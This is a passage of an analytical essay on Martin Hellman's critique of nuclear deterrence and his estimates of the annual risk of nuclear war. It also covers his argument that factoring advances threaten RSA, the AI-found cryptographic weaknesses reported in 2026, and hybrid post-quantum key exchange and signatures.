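The defender threatens war if the challenger takes the city. But once the city has gone, the defender must choose between accepting a loss of 10 and fighting a war that means a loss of 1,000, and a rational defender gives way. A rational challenger foresees this and takes the city. Hellman is right, in this case, that the threat works only if the challenger thinks the defender capable of choosing the loss of 1,000. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, admitted much the same in a secret hearing in 1980, when he told a Senate committee,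 "That is why we sound a little crazy".

### Threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling found a solution that does not depend on madness. A state can credibly create a risk of war even when it cannot credibly threaten to start one. Troops in the city, forces on alert and poor communications might together lead to a war that nobody ordered. In a passage Weiner quotes, Schelling explains that "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control".

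In the example, suppose that any move on the city brings a 1 per cent chance of war. The challenger's expected payoff from moving is then 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −5, so the challenger does better by not moving. Even a 1 in 200 chance of war would be just enough to deter the move. If there were no risk of war, the defender would lose the city and 10 points. With the risk, the defender loses nothing if the challenger stays away and about 20 points, on average, if the challenger moves anyway. The defender therefore benefits from the risk as long as the challenger is more likely than not to hold back.

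Schelling's argument answers the irrationality premise, because the threat works even when both players calculate correctly. But deterrence then depends on a real chance of catastrophe, and somebody runs that risk in every crisis where the other side misjudges. This makes Hellman's complaint that nobody knows the size of the risk more serious.

Another answer is to commit in advance. If the defender could bind itself to retaliate before the challenger decides, the challenger would face a certain loss of 1,000 and would not challenge. In an exchange in Inference (2018), the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who opposes nuclear weapons, writes that carrying out the threat would be madness, but forming the intention to do so can be "the height of rational prudence". So this reply also meets the irrationality premise, provided the leader cannot change his mind at the last minute.

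A worse defect of an irrevocable commitment to retaliate is that nobody could stop it from being carried out after a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His judgement could not have prevented retaliation if the system had been irrevocably committed to it.

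Hellman would rather change what the challenger wants. In the book he complains that strategists have many words for threats but no settled word for inducements except "appeasement". Suppose the defender offers a concession that lowers its own payoff by 4 and raises the challenger's by 6. The challenger prefers this to the 5 it would gain from the city, the defender loses 4 instead of 10, and neither risks war. The danger is that the challenger takes the concession and then comes back for the city. Hellman responds by citing the historian Paul Kennedy, who argues that the failure of appeasement at Munich in 1938 has obscured its many successes, including Britain's repeated concessions to the United States in the late nineteenth century. These successes don't help a government identify which kind of opponent it faces, but they do show that automatically refusing concessions also rests on an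 assumption.

### A word with several meanings

Hellman also objects that the United States has never carefully defined nuclear deterrence. Official statements often suggest that the weapons exist only to prevent a nuclear attack on America or its allies, yet presidents have made nuclear threats over much less. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy said privately that it made no difference whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from ninety miles away, but he still risked war to get the missiles out of Cuba. Strategists call this compellence, because the threat was meant to make the Soviet Union act rather than refrain from acting.

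Hellman's later example is weaker. In a 2010 document, the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that met their non-proliferation obligations. It also accused Iran of violating its obligations. Newspapers read the two statements together as a threat against Iran. They may have been right, but the document contains no direct threat.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate. The Strategic Advisory Group advised Washington to be specific about which acts it wanted to prevent and ambiguous about how it would respond, and opposed a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. This advice defends vague responses, so it doesn't answer Hellman's complaint, which is about vague aims. The replies about credibility don't address the practical consequence of his complaint, which is that even if nuclear weapons have prevented nuclear attacks, that is no evidence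 that they also prevent chemical attacks, invasions of allies or the loss of a distant city.

### Leaders who could not legally drive

Another of Hellman's premises is that a leader can start a nuclear war while too drunk to drive. His evidence is uneven. He cites Boris Yeltsin's alcoholism and a telephone transcript about Richard Nixon from 11 October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War. The British prime minister had asked to speak to Nixon, and Henry Kissinger wanted his assistant to put the call off because Nixon had been "loaded" when he and Kissinger last talked. The lecture also lists Tony Blair among leaders with "persistent problems with alcohol", but the book's only evidence is Blair's own account of having a drink before dinner and up to half a bottle of wine with it, an amount he thought was at the limit. That doesn't show he was ever unfit to make a decision.

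One good example is enough, however, if a single person can order a launch. In the Kissinger call, staff kept a president out of a conversation, but this informal safeguard would help little if the president gave an order himself.

Schelling's reply is not reassuring here. An unpredictable leader adds to the danger that makes a threat believable, which makes deterrence more effective but also less safe. Sober leaders are a problem too. Weiner cites experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people took reckless gambles to avoid a loss, and a defender about to lose a city is in that position. She adds that American strategy now leaves less room for such errors. A threat of total destruction is hard to misread, but plans for limited strikes, tailored to each opponent, depend on that opponent correctly reading a finely graded message during a crisis.

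### The long peace

The best evidence against Hellman is that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a war against each other. He concedes in the book that nuclear weapons have probably lengthened the time between world wars, since only 21 years separated the first two and there has been no third. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other in limited conflicts, as India and Pakistan did in 1999, but never in an all-out war.

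This counts heavily against the claim that deterrence cannot work because its logic is faulty. States have evidently behaved as if the threats were real. But scholars disagree about how much of the peace nuclear weapons explain. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) reviews four books which argue that these weapons have calmed competition between states less than the theory predicts. The reviewer also finds in the books some forces that do restrain this competition.

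Luck could instead explain the long peace. Weiner notes that when Kennedy threatened the Soviet leadership in 1962, he and his advisers did not know that nuclear weapons in Cuba were already usable. Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear weapons whose letter prompted Dupuy's reply in Inference, grants that deterrence works "reasonably well" but says that this is the problem, because a single failure could be a catastrophe. That seems right. The long peace rebuts the charge that deterrence is illogical, but it does not establish how likely deterrence is to fail in any given year.

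### From missiles to hacking

In 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee that the country needed more offensive capacity in cyberspace "to get to that point of deterrence". Hellman quotes him and asks how logical cyber-deterrence is. He answers mostly by listing the faults of nuclear deterrence and says little about how the two compare.

The irrationality premise doesn't apply well to cyber deterrence. Suppose a hacker's theft is worth 5 to the state behind it and the victim loses 10, and that if the victim retaliated, the attacker would lose 8 and the victim another 2. Retaliation would not be suicidal, as it would be in a nuclear war. A rational victim might accept the further loss of 2 to discourage the next theft, so deterrence wouldn't require anyone to seem irrational.

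Attribution, or finding out who was responsible, causes more difficulty. A missile can be traced to its origin, while a hacker can work through computers in other countries or imitate another group. With these numbers, the attacker expects to gain unless the chance of being identified and punished is above 5 in 8. In the nuclear example, a chance of 1 in 200 was enough to deter because the punishment was enormous. Cyber-deterrence therefore needs a much more reliable threat, and retaliation based on a mistaken attribution would punish a bystander.

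Small attacks are also constant. If each theft does the victim one unit of harm and retaliating does the victim two, retaliation is worthwhile only if it prevents more than two other thefts, and a threat of massive retaliation for a minor theft would be hard to believe. Secrecy is another problem. A government can display its missiles, but if it reveals how it would break into a network, the owner can fix the flaw. The Defense Department accepted part of this argument in its 2023 cyber strategy, which said that cyber weapons held in reserve have little deterrent effect on their own, whereas Rogers had hoped that more offensive capacity would bring deterrence.

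Of Hellman's premises, the one about undefined terms fits cyberspace best. A threat might well deter an attack that would black out a city, but not daily theft and spying. A government that calls both aims "cyber-deterrence" can point to success in one while failing at the other. His worry about unknown risk applies less, at least to small attacks, because they happen often enough for people to count how many succeed and fail.

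## Estimating rare disasters from a short record: nuclear war and broken encryption

Nuclear war between the superpowers, unlike small cyberattacks, has never happened, so we can't estimate its risk by counting past cases. Hellman thinks people can still estimate the annual risk well enough to judge whether it is acceptable. He applies similar reasoning to factoring, where the record is also short but includes several breakthroughs.

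### What 500 years means for a child

Hellman supposes that nuclear deterrence can be expected to work for 500 years before it fails and destroys civilisation. He says most people find that optimistic, yet it amounts to playing Russian roulette with the life of a child born today, whose expected lifetime is about a sixth of 500 years. If deterrence can be expected to work for only 100 years, the child's odds of survival are worse than even.

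The 500 years has to be an average. If deterrence were certain to last exactly 500 years, a child born today would be in no danger. Hellman assumes that the annual risk never changes, so an average of 500 years means a risk of 1 in 500 each year. If the annual risk is *p*, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance of getting through all *n* years safely. With *p* = 1/500 and a life of 80 years, this gives 15 per cent, a little less than one in six. With *p* = 1/100 it gives 55 per cent.

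The risk was certainly not constant in the past. In his book chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. He uses a constant annual risk because nobody knows when the next such month will come. This introduces little error if every lifetime contains a mixture of good and bad years, but more if the whole era might be either safe or dangerous. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent and stays there. The average is 1 per cent, but the chance of war in 80 years is 43 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if the annual risk were known to be 1 per cent.

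### An estimate built on one crisis

Hellman published his first risk analysis in 2008, in the magazine of an engineering honour society. It covers only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his Stanford students, explains the four steps:

1. Three events in 50 years could have started such a crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later plan for American missile defences in eastern Europe. That is 6 per cent a year.
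2. One of the three did lead to a crisis. A third of 6 per cent is 2 per cent a year.
3. He puts the chance that a crisis like that of 1962 leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, which gives 0.2 to 1 per cent a year.
4. He puts the chance that first use grows into full-scale war at 10 to 50 per cent as well, which gives 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year.

The result is one war every 200 to 5,000 years on average. In a summary of the analysis, Hellman compares this risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, since a modern plant has less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. He calls the estimate a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out every trigger except Cuba.

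The number of possible triggers cancels out in the first two steps. Multiplying 3/50 by 1/3 gives 1/50, and the result would be the same if he had counted ten triggers instead of three. The only data in the estimate is therefore one crisis in 50 years. By the usual statistical standard, that is compatible with anything from one crisis every 9 years to one every 2,000.

Step 3 depends on what people remembered. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 per cent. Hellman discounts Bundy's figure because the Americans didn't know about the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba or the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines nearby. This is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic, but Kennedy didn't know about these weapons either, so they don't show that his guess was well founded.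 With Bundy's 1 per cent in step 3 and the lowest figure in step 4, the estimated risk drops to one war in 50,000 years. Hellman suspects that most people would insist on at least 10,000 years, so his verdict depends heavily on whom he believes. The low end of his range is also not a true lower bound, since the guesses in steps 3 and 4 may be too high.

Looking at near misses is still sensible. Hellman's best example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on take-off, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Hellman told the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that Concorde had already suffered 57 tyre failures, at least 30 times the rate of other airliners, and that six had pierced a tank (Hellman (2020), *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*).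 Anyone who counted only crashes would have missed the danger. But engineers could have estimated the last two steps, the fire and the crash, from fires on other aircraft. Nuclear strategists have no comparable record to use, and Hellman suggests war games as a partial substitute.

### One pull of the trigger every 15 years

Hellman later preferred a simpler argument, set out in Hellman and Cerf (2021), *An existential discussion*. An annual risk of 10 per cent is too high, because the world has survived about 60 years of deterrence. A risk of 0.1 per cent is too low, because it implies current policies could last about 1,000 years. That leaves 1 per cent, by which he means between 0.3 and 3 per cent.

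Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes this risk as "nuclear roulette", with one pull of the trigger, or a one-in-six chance of nuclear war, every 15 years. That works out at 1.2 per cent a year, which he rounds to 1. He thought the war in Ukraine had raised the rate to one pull a year, or about 17 per cent. Even at that rate, four years would pass without a nuclear war almost half the time, so getting through four years without one would not prove him wrong.

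The same formula shows how much people can learn from the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in an 80-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | almost 100% |
| 3% | 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 46% | 55% |
| 0.2% | 86% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 8% |

Hellman is right to reject an annual risk of 10 per cent, but 77 years without nuclear war are unsurprising at any annual risk of 1 per cent or less. Such a run is twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, which is weak evidence for the lower figure. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the risk is near 1 per cent or far below it.

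Hellman therefore has to rely on his other reason for rejecting an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, that 1,000 years would bring ten to twenty crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis. He puts the risk of full-scale war in each at more than 10 per cent. One such crisis every 60 years, at 10 per cent each, gives an annual risk of only 0.17 per cent. To reach 1 per cent, each would need a 60 per cent chance of ending in war, or lesser crises would have to make up the difference. He expects about 100 lesser crises in 1,000 years, so each would need a risk of about 8 per cent, nearly as high as his minimum for a crisis like Cuba. His own figures fit an annual risk of a few tenths of a per cent better than 1 per cent. Even at 0.17 per cent, the chance of a nuclear war during a child's lifetime is about one in eight, which few people would call acceptable.

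### Is a number any use?

Vinton Cerf, who helped invent the internet's basic protocols and has been Hellman's friend for 50 years, agrees that the risk is too high but sees no need to quantify it. In his half of the 2021 article, he argues that mathematics confuses many people, that others can twist an estimate to support whatever they like, and that any positive risk of global nuclear war is unacceptable. He prefers Hellman's analogy: if a man in an explosive vest sat down beside you and explained that he was not a suicide bomber, because the buttons were in Washington and Moscow, you would still get away as fast as you could.

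Cerf's image may persuade more people, but it doesn't help them choose between policies. Some experts think that retiring missiles or promising never to strike first would make war more likely. Hellman told the National Academies that a change which would be dangerous if the annual risk were 0.0001 per cent might be highly desirable if it were 1 per cent. That is a strong argument for estimating the risk, even roughly. But Cerf is right that numbers can easily mislead, as the choice between Kennedy's guess and Bundy's shows.

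In *How risky is nuclear optimism?* (2011), Hellman called for Congress to request a National Academies study of the risk. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory credits an earlier proposal of his with leading to the study that Congress eventually ordered. But the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) covers ways of assessing the risk, not its size. The Academies' second report (2024) says that a reliable analysis must in principle include every route to disaster, which Hellman's Cuban calculation doesn't do and wasn't meant to do. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the book that contains Hellman's, Scouras concludes that no single method is enough to assess the risk.

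The largest survey of experts gives lower figures than Hellman's. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045. PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* defines a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths and reports a median estimate of 5 per cent from the experts and 1 per cent from the superforecasters. Spread evenly over 21 years, these come to about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. Hellman's 1 per cent a year would give 19 per cent over the same period. The experts' figure means about one catastrophe in 400 years, close to the 500 years in the lecture.

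More recent estimates leave the probability of nuclear war uncertain. Open Nuclear Network's *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) calls a nuclear conflict between those two countries a low-probability outcome. According to Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*, Gross suggested 2 per cent a year for all nuclear war, a figure he called crude. He converted it to about 35 years, which is when the accumulated chance passes one half; the average wait would be 50 years. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, warns that even a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year accumulates.

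### Has the government really never looked?

Hellman writes in the lecture that there is "no evidence" that the US government has investigated the risk that deterrence will fail and civilisation will be destroyed. He had found no unclassified study, and neither people with clearances nor senior staff at Strategic Command had told him of a secret one.

That is now out of date. In May 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, said at Brookings (2021), "We do now measure the risk of a strategic deterrence failure every day". The command repeated this to the Senate in March 2022. The word "now" suggests the practice was new, so Hellman may well have been right in 2017. The daily measurement may also differ from what he wanted, because a command can track whether danger is rising this week without estimating how long deterrence will last.

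The US government has put numbers on narrower nuclear risks. According to Bunn, US agencies estimated in 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. A 1957 Army report proposed acceptable rates for accidents with nuclear weapons. In an analysis of the report, Hellman quotes its reasoning that the nation could survive more catastrophes at a similar rate because it had survived past ones.

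### Heads, heads, heads, tails, tails

Hellman says his nuclear work made him notice a similar overconfidence among cryptographers. RSA depends on factoring being hard, but factoring became much easier three times in three decades. In the 1970s Michael Morrison and John Brillhart factored a 128-bit number. In the 1980s Richard Schroeppel's sieving method roughly doubled the length of the numbers people could factor, and in the 1990s the number field sieve roughly doubled it again. No comparable advance followed, and many mathematicians concluded that factoring methods had reached a limit.

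Hellman treats each decade as a coin toss, with heads meaning a major advance. By 2017 the sequence was HHHTT, assuming no major advance in the rest of the 2010s. He argues that nobody who saw a coin land that way should confidently predict tails for the 2020s.

He gives no probability, but one can be calculated with a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss after *h* heads in *n* tosses is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For HHHTT this is 4/7, or 57 per cent. If only the last two decades (TT) are relevant, it is 1/4.

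The choice of a decade as the unit is arbitrary but makes little difference. If each year is a toss instead, a record of three advances in 50 years gives a 52 per cent chance of at least one in the next ten, and a record of 20 years without any gives 32 per cent. The dates assigned to advances matter more. John Pollard first described the idea behind the number field sieve in 1988, and if the sieve counts as an advance of the 1980s, the sequence becomes HHTTT and the chance of heads falls to 3/7.

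A more serious objection is that the three advances were not independent. All three methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored. For example, dividing 10² by 91 leaves 9, which is 3², so 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. Each advance found such pairs faster. Mathematicians may have already made most of the improvements this idea allows, in which case the early advances are weak evidence about the future.

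But when one idea runs out, somebody can still have another. In 2013 researchers found a much faster way to solve discrete logarithms in certain number systems. It did not break the key exchange that Hellman invented, which uses a different kind of number system, but it came in one of his "tails" decades and surprised many specialists. The coin analogy also depends on a steady amount of effort, whereas AI systems have greatly increased the amount of mathematical searching. Even the sceptic's 1/4 is a high chance of losing the encryption that protects most commerce, so Hellman's modest conclusion holds up well.

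### What happened in the 2020s

Published factoring records grew slowly after the lecture. In February 2020 a team from France and the United States, still using the number field sieve, factored an 829-bit number, only 61 bits longer than the record set in 2009.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. NIST had told US agencies to stop signing with keys of that length by the end of 2013. Neither finding shows that the longer keys in use today are at risk.

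The NSA issued a broader warning on 2 December, as Segal (2026) recounts in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*. It cited weaknesses that AI companies had reported and urged operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies backed the advice within hours, and Britain's cyber security agency issued a similar call. Bitcoin's price fell and Elon Musk declared older protocols insecure, although US agencies had said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

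Anthropic and OpenAI added on 5 December that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software, and that they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

They named no algorithm. The advice to replace public-key systems suggests the weakness is in those systems, and the companies' haste suggests they take it seriously. But it might affect elliptic curves, a newer basis for key exchange, rather than RSA, or only some key sizes, so outsiders cannot yet count the 2020s as heads. The episode still supports Hellman's general point that mathematicians could discover such a weakness before a quantum computer arrives.

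### A second lock

To guard against this danger, Hellman proposes running a backup system all the time. For key exchange, two people would agree on one key by the usual public method and another by an unrelated method, then combine the two. They could use XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. An attacker who learns the first key but not the second knows nothing about the result, because every result is equally likely. They could instead put both keys through a hash function, which scrambles its input into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse.

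For the second key, he suggests an old-fashioned backup in which a central office shares a master key with each user. Whenever two users want to talk, the office sends them a fresh key encrypted under their master keys. No advance in factoring would weaken this system. But somebody has to deliver the master keys, a task that public-key cryptography eliminated, and anybody who breaks into the office can recover every key it has issued.

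Hellman proposes signing each message twice, the second time with Ralph Merkle's tree signatures. To sign a single bit, Bob picks two random secrets, publishes the hash of each, and later reveals the first secret for 0 or the second for 1. A longer message needs a pair of secrets for every bit, and each set of pairs can be used for only one message. Merkle's tree makes this practical because Bob publishes only one value for many one-time public keys. He hashes the keys together two at a time, then does the same with the results until one value is left. With 1,024 one-time keys, the tree has ten levels, so ten extra hashes let anyone check that a key belongs to it.

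Adding a backup early matters more for key exchange than for signatures. A spy can record encrypted traffic now and read it after a breakthrough, so a backup added later doesn't protect messages already sent. But a future breakthrough won't help a forger fool somebody who checks a signature today.

Much of this now exists. Current web browsers combine an elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM, a method NIST standardised in August 2024, and hash the two secrets together much as Hellman proposed. ML-KEM is also a public-key system, so it needs no central office. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic reaching it used post-quantum key exchange. Signatures are changing more slowly. NIST approved two versions of Merkle's scheme in 2020 and a third, SLH-DSA, in 2024. With SLH-DSA, the signer does not have to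 track which keys have already been used, but each signature takes up at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 256 for a common RSA signature.

Hellman's advice differs from the NSA's guidance for national security systems on one point. He wants to add a second system and keep the first, while the NSA lets operators replace the old method with the new one, because a single method is easier to build and check than two combined. His argument about short records applies to the new methods too, because mathematicians have spent less time attacking them. In 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition, in about an hour. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on live web traffic three years earlier but combined it with an elliptic-curve exchange, so the break did not expose what people had sent.
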